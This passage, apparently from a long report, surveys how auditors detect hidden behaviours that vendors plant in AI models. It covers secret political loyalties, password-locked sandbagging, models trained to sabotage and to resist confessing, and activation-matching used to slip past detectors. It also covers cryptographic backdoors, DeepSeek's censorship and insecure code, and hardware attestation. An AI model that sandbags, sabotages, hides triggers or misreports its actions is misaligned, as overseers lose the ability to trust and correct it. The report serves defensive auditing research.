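Lamerton and Roger audited the models at five levels of knowledge. At each level they used five black-box techniques: asking about the loyalty directly, supplying the first words of an answer, supplying the first words of the model's supposedly private notes, having the model continue raw text, and letting it write both sides of a conversation. Each technique produced 30 answers per model, for a total of 150 per model at each level. The table shows the share of those answers in which the model revealed or displayed the loyalty.

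| What the auditor knew | 1.5 billion weights | 7 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Models can be secretly loyal to someone | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The trigger, but not the politician | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The politician, but not the trigger | 4.7% | 3.3% | 6.0% |
| Both | 4.7% | 13.3% | 16.7% |

When the auditor knew the politician's name but not the trigger, the most successful technique was direct questioning of the middle-sized model, which worked in 17% of answers. Even a rate of 3.3% could be useful, because it means that 5 of 150 answers revealed the loyalty, and an auditor needs only one good lead. A technique that never succeeded in 150 answers could still have a true success rate of up to about 2%, so a much larger audit might have found something.

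Recognising a good lead is harder, though, because models under this kind of questioning often invent secret objectives to satisfy the auditor. Lamerton and Roger gave an AI judge a full description of the planted loyalty and had it look for real revelations. They checked the 106 answers it flagged and found that only 71 were correct. An auditor without that description would have had even more trouble telling real revelations from invented ones.

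The researchers also used Petri, which role-plays whole conversations with the model. Petri never set off the loyalty without the politician's name, even when its instructions described the trigger. This fits the training, because the model refuses an auditor who plays an angry extremist but supports the wrong politician.

When Petri had both the favoured politician's name and the trigger, each of the three models showed the loyalty in 40% to 50% of its 20 conversations. But the original 1.5-billion-weight model, which had no planted loyalty, looked loyal in 70% of its conversations. Small models sometimes encourage extremists of any kind, so an auditor needs a comparison. The researchers repeated the test on the middle-sized model with four other politicians' names. On three of Petri's four measures, that model behaved worse for the favoured politician than for the others.

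An auditor with no information could in principle run that comparison for every plausible name and trigger. With 200 names, 50 triggers and 20 conversations for each combination, this would take 200,000 conversations. The search could be much smaller for a commercial product, because the vendor, its investors and its main competitors make a short list of names, although the triggers are harder to list.

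### Searching the training data

Lamerton and Roger had more success with the training data. They mixed the loyalty conversations into ordinary ones, at 12.5%, 6.25% or 3.125% of the total, and trained a new model on each mixture. These models still showed the loyalty in 56% to 65% of conversations with the trigger. They then drew 100 random conversations from each mixture and asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to rate, from 1 to 5, how concerning each one was as training data. They gave it no hint about loyalties or politicians.

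| Share of planted conversations | Given the top rating | Of those, planted |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 |

One correct flag is enough to start an investigation, and a person can read three to seven conversations in a few minutes. The flagged conversations contained both the politician's name and the trigger, so the auditor did not need to guess them. This is a large advantage over questioning the finished model.

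Detection worked partly because the planted conversations encouraged political violence, which stands out in a data set. A few thousand conversations in which an assistant recommends the vendor's own cloud service would look like ordinary customer support. A vendor can also instil a behaviour without writing it into the training data. In *Distill to Detect*, Talaei, Chinta and colleagues (2026) gave one copy of a small Llama model a system prompt telling it to prefer the soft drink Fanta. They then trained a second copy to match the first copy's word probabilities on unrelated subjects. The second copy acquired the preference, although nothing in the training text promoted Fanta.

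Above all, the auditor needs the data. Vendors rarely publish it, even for open-weight models, so this method is mainly available to the vendor or to an auditor given access to it by the vendor or a regulator.

### How far the results apply to vendors

The Fanta experiment is the closest of these studies to a commercial bias, and it also tested a way to make the bias easier to detect. Petri, instructed to look for preferences of any kind, found the bias in 33% of its sessions. Talaei and colleagues then attached a small add-on to the original model and trained it to imitate the suspect one. The add-on was too small to copy every difference between the two models, so it mostly captured the most consistent one, the preference for Fanta. The imitation mentioned Fanta much more readily, and Petri found the bias in every session. The same method raised detection of a planted preference for owls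 from 37% to 70%.

This method requires both the suspect model and the model it came from, which an owner may have if a contractor fine-tuned a public model. Customers of a hosted service have neither. The researchers also concede that their add-on resembled the way they had planted the bias, which may have made the bias easier to detect. Larger add-ons of a more common type raised detection of the Fanta bias to only 47%. Other methods fine-tune the suspect model itself. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) did this in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* to tell seven AuditBench models from an unmodified one.

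Behaviours hidden by vendors could be easier or harder to find than those planted by researchers. Researchers usually add a behaviour in a short, separate round of fine-tuning, which can leave a clear trace in the activations. A behaviour that a vendor mixed into months of training might leave a fainter trace. On the other hand, AuditBench's models were specially trained not to confess, a step that a vendor might skip. A vendor that included it could do more than these researchers did, with better data and a larger budget.

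*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes a UK AI Security Institute test of how well models can be made to hide sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, from auditors. One team prepared five versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Two did badly on certain tasks unless the prompt contained a password, and the other three performed normally. A second team had 160 person-hours and access to the models' activations, but could not train the models at first. It classified only one of the five correctly, missing one of the sandbagging models and wrongly flagging all three normal ones.

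The first team had given the innocent models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, which set off false alarms. It had also trained the saboteurs to imitate the answers of a real weaker model, so their mistakes looked natural. When the auditors could also fine-tune the models, they found the saboteur they had missed but still classified only two of the five correctly.

Taylor and colleagues think their method represents a malicious developer fairly well, but that it may produce models that are harder to detect than ones that learn to underperform by accident. If a model decides to underperform, its written reasoning may show this. The models they trained had learned to give worse answers without making such a decision, so their reasoning contained no evidence of one. An owner who finds nothing suspicious in a model's reasoning therefore has only weak reassurance about the vendor.

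Most of the models in these experiments are also much smaller than leading products. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) is an exception. It used five versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, three of them trained to sabotage Anthropic's own work, for example by deleting data or breaking code. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 test conversations. A researcher who did not know which models were which had two hours to review the results, and he identified all five correctly.

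The automated auditor's reports and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had recorded clear sabotage by the other two in individual conversations, but the averages obscured these examples and its summary omitted them. The researcher found them by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores. This is a good result for a large commercial model, but the saboteurs had no training in concealment, and some wrote in their reasoning that they wanted to harm Anthropic. The auditor also worked for the vendor and knew what kind of behaviour to look for.

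It is unclear whether larger models are harder to audit. A more capable model may be better at recognising a test, but getting it to describe itself may also be easier. In Shenoy and colleagues' tests on three sizes of Qwen, their add-on produced correct descriptions 38% of the time with the 0.6-billion-weight model and 77% with the 14-billion-weight model.

All of these experiments put the behaviour in the weights and gave the auditors the resulting model. They therefore don't measure how often auditors would find a behaviour in another layer of a hosted product, such as the system prompt or a classifier.

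## Political censorship in DeepSeek's models and inspection of open weights

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion weights that anyone could download and examine without asking the company. Users soon found that it would not discuss some political subjects, such as the Tiananmen protests of 1989. R1 was a finished product, unlike the AuditBench models, in which researchers had planted the behaviours themselves.

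### The filter in the app and the censorship in the weights

*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) reports that software on DeepSeek's servers monitors questions and answers in the company's official app and interrupts or overwrites replies on sensitive topics. This also affects accounts outside China. *Controlling information in the age of AI* tested DeepSeek's chatbot and two other Chinese chatbots in simplified Chinese, using accounts set to New York, and all three kept strictly to official positions.

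Someone who downloads R1 does not get that software, so any remaining censorship must come from the weights or from something the new host added. Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) found in *R1dacted* that much of it remained. R1 normally writes out its reasoning before it answers, but on sensitive questions it often left the reasoning empty and gave a stock reply, either a refusal or a statement of the Chinese government's position. For example, when asked about the historical background of Taiwan's independence movement, it answered that Taiwan had always been part of China.

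To collect such questions, the researchers took topics from 1,965 articles that had disappeared from the Chinese internet and gathered questions on them from Reddit, Twitter and GPT-4o. They discarded any question that one of three other models flagged as harmful. This filter was important because many prompts in an older public collection were harmful requests that happened to concern China, and OpenAI's o3-mini-high also refused about 83% of that collection. About 10,030 questions remained that R1 censored and the other models did not. Since the researchers kept only censored questions, this total does not measure how often R1 censors. Of R1's replies to these questions, 97.3% were stock statements and 2.7% were refusals, so an auditor who counted only refusals would have missed nearly all of the censorship.

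*Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) found contrary evidence when it put 100 questions on sensitive Chinese topics to several models. R1's answers deviated clearly from those of the mostly Western comparison models, but the answers of a copy hosted by Amazon did not. A host can add its own instructions or format the input differently, which might explain the difference. An owner therefore can't assume that every copy of R1 behaves like the one somebody else tested.

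The trigger can also be in a document the user didn't write. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) gave eight Chinese models plain questions about company reports. R1 and two later DeepSeek models, reached through DeepSeek's own service, each refused five questions about the drinks company Kweichow Moutai, mainly because the passages supplied with the questions mentioned Chinese political leaders. Such refusals were rare, at 18 in 23,736 attempts, and no model from outside China refused any question.

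### What Chinese rules require

China's Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since 15 August 2023, require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibit content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) explains that companies must prevent such content by screening it and retraining their models. Services that could influence public opinion need a security assessment and must register their algorithms before release. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the regulator that questioned Nvidia about the H20, audits compliance. Providers therefore have a legal reason to censor both in the app and in the weights.

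Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, DeepSeek's model refused about 36% of the time and GPT-4o never did. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the models from outside China. Training on Chinese text, which decades of censorship have shaped, could explain some of this. But the gap between Chinese and foreign models shrank on 30 less sensitive topics, and it was much larger than the gap between Chinese and English prompts to the same model. Pan and Xu think companies deliberately restrict answers to comply with the rules, though they caution that their comparison cannot prove the cause.

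A pro-Beijing slant on its own is weaker evidence of intent than a refusal, because models that no Chinese regulator approves show it too. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, reports that GPT-4o and Claude Opus also gave answers friendlier to Beijing in Chinese than in English.

The rules are public, so a well-informed buyer can expect some censorship, but users get little explanation when they encounter it. In its standard refusal, R1 gives only the reason that it is designed to provide "helpful and harmless responses", and it gives a stock statement about Taiwan without any notice.

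### How much censorship the US government measured

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the American standards institute NIST, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones in September 2025. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Communist Party narratives, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. The absolute rates were modest. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that, on one data set, 5% of DeepSeek V3.1's English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones matched such talking points.

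In December, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* called R1-0528, an update of R1, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. R1-0528's answers to questions in Chinese agreed with about 26% of the talking points. CAISI had enlarged its set of questions by then, so this figure can't be compared with the September ones.

CAISI has a stake in the results. Its September announcement quoted the Commerce Secretary as saying the results showed that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". But its finding agrees with the academic ones. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), which tested a newer model, covered only capability and cost. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) fills part of that gap. The smaller V4 Flash complied with 96% of harmless requests but only 18% of requests involving criticism of China that Western media and human rights groups commonly report. V4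 Pro's compliance fell by 55 percentage points, while ten of the 19 models compared showed a drop of less than 10 points.

Owners of open weights can try to train the censorship out. *Six misconceptions about large language models* describes versions of R1 that refused less, without losing much ability, after others fine-tuned them on factual answers or edited them directly. Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, reports that a DeepSeek model denied there was evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, while a model distilled from it acknowledged the camps. But *Guided Intelligence*, from Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, found that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove the official slant. These findings are compatible if refusals are easier to remove than slanted wording, which is also harder to measure.

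### Less secure code for Tibet

In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* that R1 wrote less secure code when its system prompt mentioned subjects that the Communist Party considers sensitive. A programmer could overlook this effect more easily than a refusal or a party slogan.

The researchers ran the full model from its public weights, so its answers did not pass through DeepSeek's filters. They wrote 50 programming tasks and combined each with 121 versions of the system prompt. In a typical version, they told R1 that it was writing code for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan. The added details were irrelevant to the tasks. They ran each combination five times, which gave 30,250 answers per model. Another language model rated the security of the code from 1 to 5. In a check of 85 answers, it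 agreed with a human 91% of the time on whether the code was vulnerable.

When prompts had no added words, 19% of R1's answers contained vulnerable code. The rate rose to 27.2% when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. This is a relative increase of 43%, which CrowdStrike rounds up to "almost 50%". Mentioning Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, also made the code significantly less secure.

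This is close to the matched test that would have helped in the dispute over Claude, but the Tibet figure is weaker than it looks. One version of the prompt produces 50 × 5 = 250 answers, so 27.2% is 68 vulnerable answers, compared with about 48 at the baseline rate. If the baseline also rests on 250 independent answers, chance would produce a gap of that size about 3% of the time. With 120 altered prompts to compare, about six would cross the usual 5% threshold by chance. The comparison also changes two things at once, the industrial control system and Tibet. The clustering of effects on subjects that Chinese censors care about is more persuasive, since chance would have scattered them.

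The refusals are stronger evidence. R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always complied. R1 often planned the whole program in its reasoning, sometimes after noting that the group was sensitive, and then answered with a one-line refusal. CrowdStrike called this an "intrinsic kill switch". No outside filter was running, so the refusals had to come from the weights.

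CrowdStrike wrote that it lacked the information to explain the insecure code, but thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained R1 to produce it. It suggested emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow behaviour has unplanned effects on others. Training R1 to follow the party line may have taught it to associate certain names with something bad, which then made its code less secure. If so, DeepSeek intended the refusals, but the insecure code would be a side effect it may not have known about.

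The company sells security products and ends its article with an offer of a free trial, so it profits if customers worry about AI-written code. But another laboratory could easily check its test by running much the same experiment, because the weights are public and the article lists the added phrases.

### Finding a behaviour without knowing the trigger

CrowdStrike could guess which words to try because China's political taboos are well known. An auditor looking for a vendor's commercial secrets may not know what to try. Comparing the internal activations of two models can suggest where to look. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) did this for R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3 and found a feature in each model's activations associated with alignment to the Chinese government. The researchers then measured each feature's influence by strengthening and weakening it on 30 political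 questions.

A second method tries to locate unusual behaviour with no idea of what it is. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, start with the suspect model and a public model they assume to be clean, preferably from the same family. They proceed as follows:

1. Run the suspect on about 10,000 ordinary user prompts and record its activations in every layer.
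2. Fine-tune the clean model until it produces nearly the same activations on those prompts.
3. Give both models a broader set of prompts and measure how far their activations still differ.

For a prompt x, the score is the sum over all layers of the distance between the two models' activations:

score(x) = Σ ‖h_clean(x) − h_suspect(x)‖.

The ordinary prompts almost never contain a rare trigger, so the clean model learns to imitate everything about the suspect model except the hidden behaviour. The two models' outputs should then differ most on prompts that contain the trigger or resemble it. The method is practical because an auditor who does not know the trigger may still have something close to it among the test prompts.

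The researchers tested this with 518 groups of ten prompts. They had planted a behaviour in one model, which answered with a quotation from the villain Voldemort whenever the user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Prompts that merely mentioned Harry Potter did not trigger it, but they scored six standard deviations above the average. The table gives scores in standard deviations from the average, using a variant that compares only the direction of the activations. Near misses are prompts that resemble the trigger without meeting its condition.

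| Suspect model | Hidden behaviour | Trigger prompts | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, altered | Voldemort quotations | 204.3 | 3.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, altered | Left-wing policy advice to federal officials | 7.0 | 3.7 |
| Gemma 2, altered | Deliberate failure on multiple-choice tests | 26.3 | 3.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, as shipped | Censorship of Chinese politics | 5.0 | −0.3 |
| DeepSeek 7B, as shipped | Censorship of Chinese politics | 0.9 | −0.3 |

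The result for Alibaba's shipped Qwen model is fairly clear. Questions on sensitive Chinese politics ranked first among all 518 groups, while the same procedure on Meta's Llama 2 found nothing unusual about them. The signal for DeepSeek was close to noise. No relevant group made the top ten, and the overall ranking was only about one standard deviation better than a random one. The DeepSeek model tested is also much smaller and older than R1. Haselhorst and colleagues say they make no finding about intent, since the comparison shows only that something in later training changed the model's response to these topics. However, an appendix describes Qwen's censorship as deliberately trained in, which goes further than their evidence.

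The method always produces a ranking, so some group comes first even in a clean model. The researchers treat the top 5% as suspicious, which leaves a person about 26 of the 518 groups to check. They do not report how often an auditor would wrongly flag a clean model. In a side experiment on 512 random texts, the one text related to Harry Potter ranked second, between two meaningless strings of numbers. The researchers also placed a few groups near the triggers by hand, which made the test somewhat easier than a blind search. The method can't lead an auditor to a trigger that is an arbitrary password, because nothing resembles it.

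A vendor could also train the suspect model to keep its activations close to the clean model's. Haselhorst and colleagues conclude from tests on the Harry Potter model that this ruins the hidden behaviour. But at one setting the trigger still worked 48% of the time, while the Harry Potter group fell from first place to 31st, just below the threshold. The behaviour also appeared in 8% of cases where it should not have, which might expose it. Still, a vendor that wanted to give a competitor worse answers might be satisfied with a trigger that worked about half the time.

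### Testing a suspicion by fine-tuning

Limited-parameter fine-tuning is for cases where the auditor suspects a particular behaviour but doesn't know what triggers it. Kane and colleagues reason that if a model already shows the behaviour on some inputs, a small amount of fine-tuning should make it do so on all inputs.

The auditor writes a few hundred blatant examples of the behaviour, without any trigger, and trains the model on them for about 100 steps while letting only a small random share of the adjustable numbers change. Another model then scores how strongly the behaviour appears in answers to new questions. The auditor repeats the training with all the numbers free to change and divides:

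R = score with limited training / score with full training.

A value near 1 means that the small push was enough. Some behaviours are easier to learn than others, so R means little until the auditor compares it with R for the same behaviour in a clean model, or for other behaviours in the same model.

Kane and colleagues planted five bad habits in models, which showed them only when the system prompt indicated that nobody would review the answers. Ten prompting techniques failed to distinguish these models from clean ones. Fine-tuning with 5% of the weights free to change distinguished all five. When the researchers compared different behaviours within the same model, the fine-tuning method failed for one of the five habits, leaving tasks unfinished. No model learned that habit well from limited training, including the one that already had it.

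The method also worked on shipped models. A large search by other researchers had found prompts that made Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B claim to have run code it had not run, but none that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. At 5%, R was 0.64 for the invented code runs and 0.00 for the other two behaviours. Safety training may have made the model especially resistant to recommending drugs, which could explain part of the difference.

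The share of numbers must also be right. No model learns anything if the share is too small, but clean models learn the behaviour just as well when it is too large. The best share varied between experiments from about 3% to 25%, and an auditor can't know it beforehand. Kane and colleagues did not establish how often the method misses a behaviour or raises a false alarm, and a positive result does not reveal the trigger. They did not test any DeepSeek models. An auditor could use the method to test whether R1 learns to write insecure code more readily than a comparable model does, though fine-tuning 671 billion weights would cost far more than the experiments so far.

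### What cryptography rules out

Better versions of these methods will find more, but no method can find everything. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved this for classifiers in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). In their example, a bank pays a company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by making a tiny change to it, perhaps in the last digits of the amount.

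They proved two main results, which differ in what the bank may inspect.

| | Black-box result | White-box result |
|---|---|---|
| What the inspector has | Answers to any inputs | The full weights and the training data |
| Models covered | Any classifier | Certain networks with one hidden layer of random weights |
| Assumption | One-way functions exist | Certain lattice problems are hard |
| What no efficient inspector can do | Find an input on which the altered and original models differ | Tell an altered model from a clean one |

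A one-way function is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and nearly all modern cryptography depends on such functions. The black-box construction uses a digital signature, the same method that protects software updates. The company adds a small program to the model that treats part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the program controls the model's decision. Nobody can produce a valid signature without the key, so testing will not set off the backdoor. An inspector with the weights might notice the program, since it is not hidden, but still could not trigger it.

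The white-box construction hides the backdoor itself. It applies to networks whose first-layer weights are drawn at random and then left fixed, so that only the output layer learns from data. Each unit in the first layer computes a cosine. The dishonest company draws the random weights from a slightly different distribution that contains a secret direction. Adding the key to an input shifts the angle in every cosine by about half a turn, and since cos(θ + π) = −cos θ, every unit changes sign and the decision flips. Telling these weights from honestly drawn ones would require solving problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe are infeasible. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar result for another kind of network with one hidden layer, under a different assumption.

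If the cryptographic assumptions hold, no fast test can correctly determine for every model whether its weights contain a backdoor. Such a test would have to work on these small networks too, and it would then break the cryptography.

The theorem does not establish that a large language model can hide a backdoor this well from someone who has its weights. Developers train all of a language model's layers, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a backdoor planted in the random starting weights would survive that training. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) cites later work that built cryptographic checks into the type of network language models use. The claim in that later work is that an inspector can't trigger the backdoor, which is weaker than claiming that an inspector can't detect it.

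An undetectable backdoor also needs a trigger that almost never occurs by accident, because ordinary testing would reveal a backdoor that ordinary inputs set off. DeepSeek's censorship is meant to affect anyone who asks about Tiananmen, so ordinary questions trigger it. Most of the commercial behaviours an owner might fear would also have to respond to ordinary inputs. For example, a vendor that wants to weaken its competitors' work needs a trigger that they supply unknowingly while doing that work, so an auditor can supply it too. A cryptographic trigger suits someone who can insert a coded phrase into the input, for instance through a web page that the model reads.

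Kaneko proves that a vendor who installs a trigger only by training on examples, some with the trigger and some without, cannot make the trigger's rule too hard for an auditor to learn. The training run must learn the rule that separates the two kinds of example, so an auditor with as many labelled examples could learn it by running the same training.

Experiments on four language models were consistent with this. When the trigger depended on one secret position in a list of 16 numbers, the altered models recognised it with 86% to 94% accuracy and the auditor's models with 85% to 93%. When it depended on a secret combination of all 16, both sets of models did no better than guessing.

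The auditor needs examples of the trigger, which a vendor will not provide. Kaneko also tried using an existing search method to obtain labels from the altered model itself. These labels were good enough for triggers that required up to eight secret phrases together, though the auditor usually needed more examples when a trigger had more than two phrases. Most attempts failed with ten phrases. The result also doesn't cover a vendor that writes the backdoor into the weights directly, as the cryptographic constructions do.

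Goldwasser and colleagues suggest controlling how the model is made instead of searching it afterwards. A vendor could prove mathematically that it ran an agreed training program on agreed data, using random numbers that the customer supplied. Producing the proof takes considerably more computation than the training, and it helps only a customer who knows what the program and data should be. If DeepSeek proved that it had trained R1 exactly as it intended, the proof would be valid even though that training produced the censorship.

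## Apple's Private Cloud Compute and proof of what software is running

A customer of a hosted AI service usually has to trust the vendor's account of what software its computers are running. In June 2024, Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* described a way for the customer's device to check this before sending any data. Private Cloud Compute (PCC) runs AI models that are too large for an iPhone or a Mac. Apple wanted to keep users' requests private from everyone, including its own staff. Users can rely on that privacy only if their devices can check which software will handle their requests. An owner who suspects a hidden change to an AI service needs the same information.

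The check relies on hashes, which are short codes computed from files. Changing a single character of a file produces a completely different hash, and with modern hash functions nobody can feasibly find two files that have the same hash. A phone can therefore identify an entire operating system by comparing a few dozen characters.

### One request, step by step

1. Before a server goes into use, Apple takes detailed images of its components, seals it and inspects it again at the data centre, while an outside observer monitors the process. Apple then issues a certificate for the server's secret keys, which never leave its security chip.
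2. Apple signs each version of the server software and enters its hashes in a public log.
3. When the server starts, its hardware checks the signatures and refuses any code that Apple has not approved for that server. Nobody can add code while the server is running, and engineers have no way to log in remotely.
4. A user asks the phone for something that needs a larger model. The phone contacts PCC through another company's relay, which hides its internet address, and presents a single-use credential that does not identify the user.
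5. Apple's load balancer, which distributes the work, proposes a group of servers. Each has an attestation signed by its hardware, which lists the hashes of its software.
6. The phone checks the certificates and looks for the hashes in the log. It encrypts the request so that only servers that pass can read it. If none passes, it sends nothing.
7. A server decrypts the request, runs the model, returns the answer and deletes the data.

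Without the log, Apple could sign a special version of the software for one person, and that person's phone would accept it. The log doesn't prevent this, but it forces Apple to list the special version where anyone can see it. In a simple log of this kind, each entry comes with a hash that also covers everything before it:

Hₙ = hash(Hₙ₋₁, entryₙ).

Removing an old entry would change every later hash, so anyone who had saved one of those hashes would notice. Apple's log is more complex but has the same property.

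Steps 4 and 5 also make it harder to give an auditor special treatment. The load balancer can't identify who sent a request, so it can't steer an auditor to a well-behaved server. The server's software could still react to the auditor's questions, but it would react the same way to anyone who asked them.

### What outsiders can examine

In October 2024, Apple released tools that run on an ordinary Mac with an Apple chip and 16 GB of memory (*Security research on Private Cloud Compute*). Researchers can check the log for consistency, download the programs in each release, start a release in a simulated server, and modify the release to see how it reacts. Apple also published the source code of some important parts, including the program on the user's device that checks attestations. Researchers have to work from machine code to understand the rest.

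Apple promised to publish each version within 90 days of logging it, or sooner if the relevant software updates came out. A harmful version could be in use for weeks before any outsider could read it. By comparison, the hidden limits on Claude Fable 5 lasted about two days. Apple said it would publish the operating system, applications and other programs, but didn't mention the weights of its models. The research tools come with demonstration models instead.

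Apple offers up to $1 million for a remote attack that takes control of a server, and up to $100,000 for a way to run code that the attestation doesn't cover. The published categories all concern unauthorised code or access to users' data. A finding that a model gave worse answers on some subject would not fit any of them, though Apple says it will consider other serious security problems.

### The move to Google's data centres

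In June 2026, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that the most demanding requests would run in Google's data centres, on Intel processors and NVIDIA graphics chips. InfoQ (2026) reports that Apple's own servers remain in use. Apple still decides which software its devices will accept, and Google Cloud describes the underlying host software as open source.

Another company now houses some of the machines, so Apple keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google hardware in the system. Where a compromised component could leak users' data, attestation must also rely on hardware from at least two independent makers. Apple planned to phase in these protections over the summer and promised researchers access to live servers as well as simulated ones.

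PCC also does more than it used to. ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' documents, has a copy of the table of contents of Apple's security guide. The table lists image generation, speech, analysis of home security video and AI agents that use tools. It also lists settings that Apple can update while a server is running, so a researcher who examines a release has to find out what those settings can change.

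### What Meta and Google leave out

Meta uses similar servers to summarise WhatsApp messages. According to the October 2026 version of Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), eligible researchers can inspect the programs, the list of withdrawn versions and the list of approved machines. For models and system prompts, Meta logs hashes but keeps the contents private. An outsider could see that Meta had replaced a system prompt, but not whether the new one corrected a spelling mistake or told the model to favour Meta's products. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, maintains the log as a simple list, so users have to trust Cloudflare not to alter old entries.

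*Private AI Compute in the cloud* (Google, 2025) describes a ledger with hashes of the application programs on Google's servers. In the system's first release, the user's phone checked that the server could use a certain key, but did not check the attestation. Google's internal systems decided which servers qualified. Google hired the security company NCC Group to review the system. The reviewers, Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, wrote in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (2025) that it was unclear whether the ledger covered every configuration file that might affect security. Only Google, and auditors with access to its internal systems, could verify what was running. Google said it planned to let outside experts inspect the attestations.

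### A listed model can still have a trigger

An attestation, like the signature on an update, identifies the software but does not show whether it is benign. If a vendor trains a trigger into a model and logs the hash of the weights, every customer's device will accept the servers that run the model.

Meta's Scam Alert, a WhatsApp feature, uses a small model on the user's phone to look for scam messages. A log lets users confirm that nobody has sent them a special version. Meta explains that this doesn't establish that the model looks only for scams, so it also gives outside researchers the weights to test. A company that sells access to a large model is less likely to give its weights away, and researchers who had them could still miss a trigger for hidden behaviour.

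The log does make any discovery more useful. If a researcher finds a trigger in a logged model, the vendor can't deny having listed that version or claim that the researcher tested a different one.

### Trusting the hardware

An attestation is only as trustworthy as the chip that signs it. Anderson and colleagues point out that whoever designs and builds the hardware can always add a hidden channel to extract data. Computing on encrypted data would avoid this in theory, but it is far too slow for AI models. Anderson and colleagues conclude that Google's design gives users strong protection against rogue employees, but not against Google "as a whole organization" deciding to expose their data.

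That exception is serious for an owner worried about vendor-hidden behaviours, because the company itself usually chooses them. Apple has much the same power over its own servers, since it designs the chips, issues the certificates and writes the phone software that checks them. The version in Google's data centres is better in this respect, because faking an attestation for the most sensitive components would require defeating hardware from two makers.

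Researchers have also broken hardware of this kind without the maker's help. Some attacks infer secrets from side effects such as the timing of memory access, and Meta notes that AMD's protection for server processors does not cover some of these attacks. Others need physical access to the machine, which is an obstacle for a thief but not for a vendor that runs its own data centre. In October 2025, academic researchers published one such attack, TEE.fail, which used equipment costing less than $1,000 to observe the traffic between a processor and its memory. They recovered keys that Intel processors use to sign attestations. Someone with such a key can sign a false statement about what a server is running.

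### Backdoors missing from the source code

People prefer to inspect source code, but computers run the machine code that a compiler makes from it. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, showed in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* that the machine code can contain a backdoor that appears nowhere in the source. His attack uses the fact that many compilers compile their own source code:

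1. The attacker changes a compiler's source so that the compiler adds a secret password whenever it compiles the Unix login program.
2. The attacker makes a second change, so that the compiler adds both changes whenever it compiles a compiler.
3. The attacker compiles this source once, installs the result and restores the original source.

Anyone who now reads the source of the login program or the compiler will find nothing wrong. But the installed compiler puts the backdoor into every new login program and every new version of itself.

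David Wheeler's reply, diverse double-compiling, uses a second compiler from an independent source. He set it out most fully in a 2009 dissertation. Let s be the compiler's source code, A the suspect compiler and T the second compiler, and write T(s) for the program that T makes from s. The tester computes

X = T(s), and then Y = X(s).

X and A contain different machine code because different compilers made them. But if both do what s specifies, they must produce the same output from the same input, so Y should match A(s) bit for bit. A should also match A(s), since A was supposedly compiled from s by itself. If A has Thompson's backdoor, A(s) will contain it and Y will not. The second compiler can be slow or have other faults, as long as it compiles s correctly and doesn't contain a matching backdoor. Wheeler proved that the method works under stated assumptions and tried it on four compilers,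 one of which contained a deliberate backdoor. A match shows that the machine code corresponds to the source, but someone still has to read the source to check that it isn't malicious.

The comparison requires a compiler that always makes the same file from the same source. Builds of ordinary software often differ for trivial reasons, such as a build date stored in the file. If developers remove these differences, the build is reproducible, and anyone can compile the published source and compare the resulting file's hash with the one in the log. When the security company Trail of Bits audited Meta's system, it gave a high severity rating to outsiders' inability to reproduce the server images.

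### Why a training run is hard to repeat

An AI model's training data and training program correspond to source code, and its weights correspond to machine code. An auditor who could repeat the training and get identical weights would know that the vendor had disclosed everything used to produce them.

Exact repetition is difficult partly because computers round numbers, so the order of additions matters. In standard 64-bit arithmetic,

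(10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ = 0, but (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 = 1.

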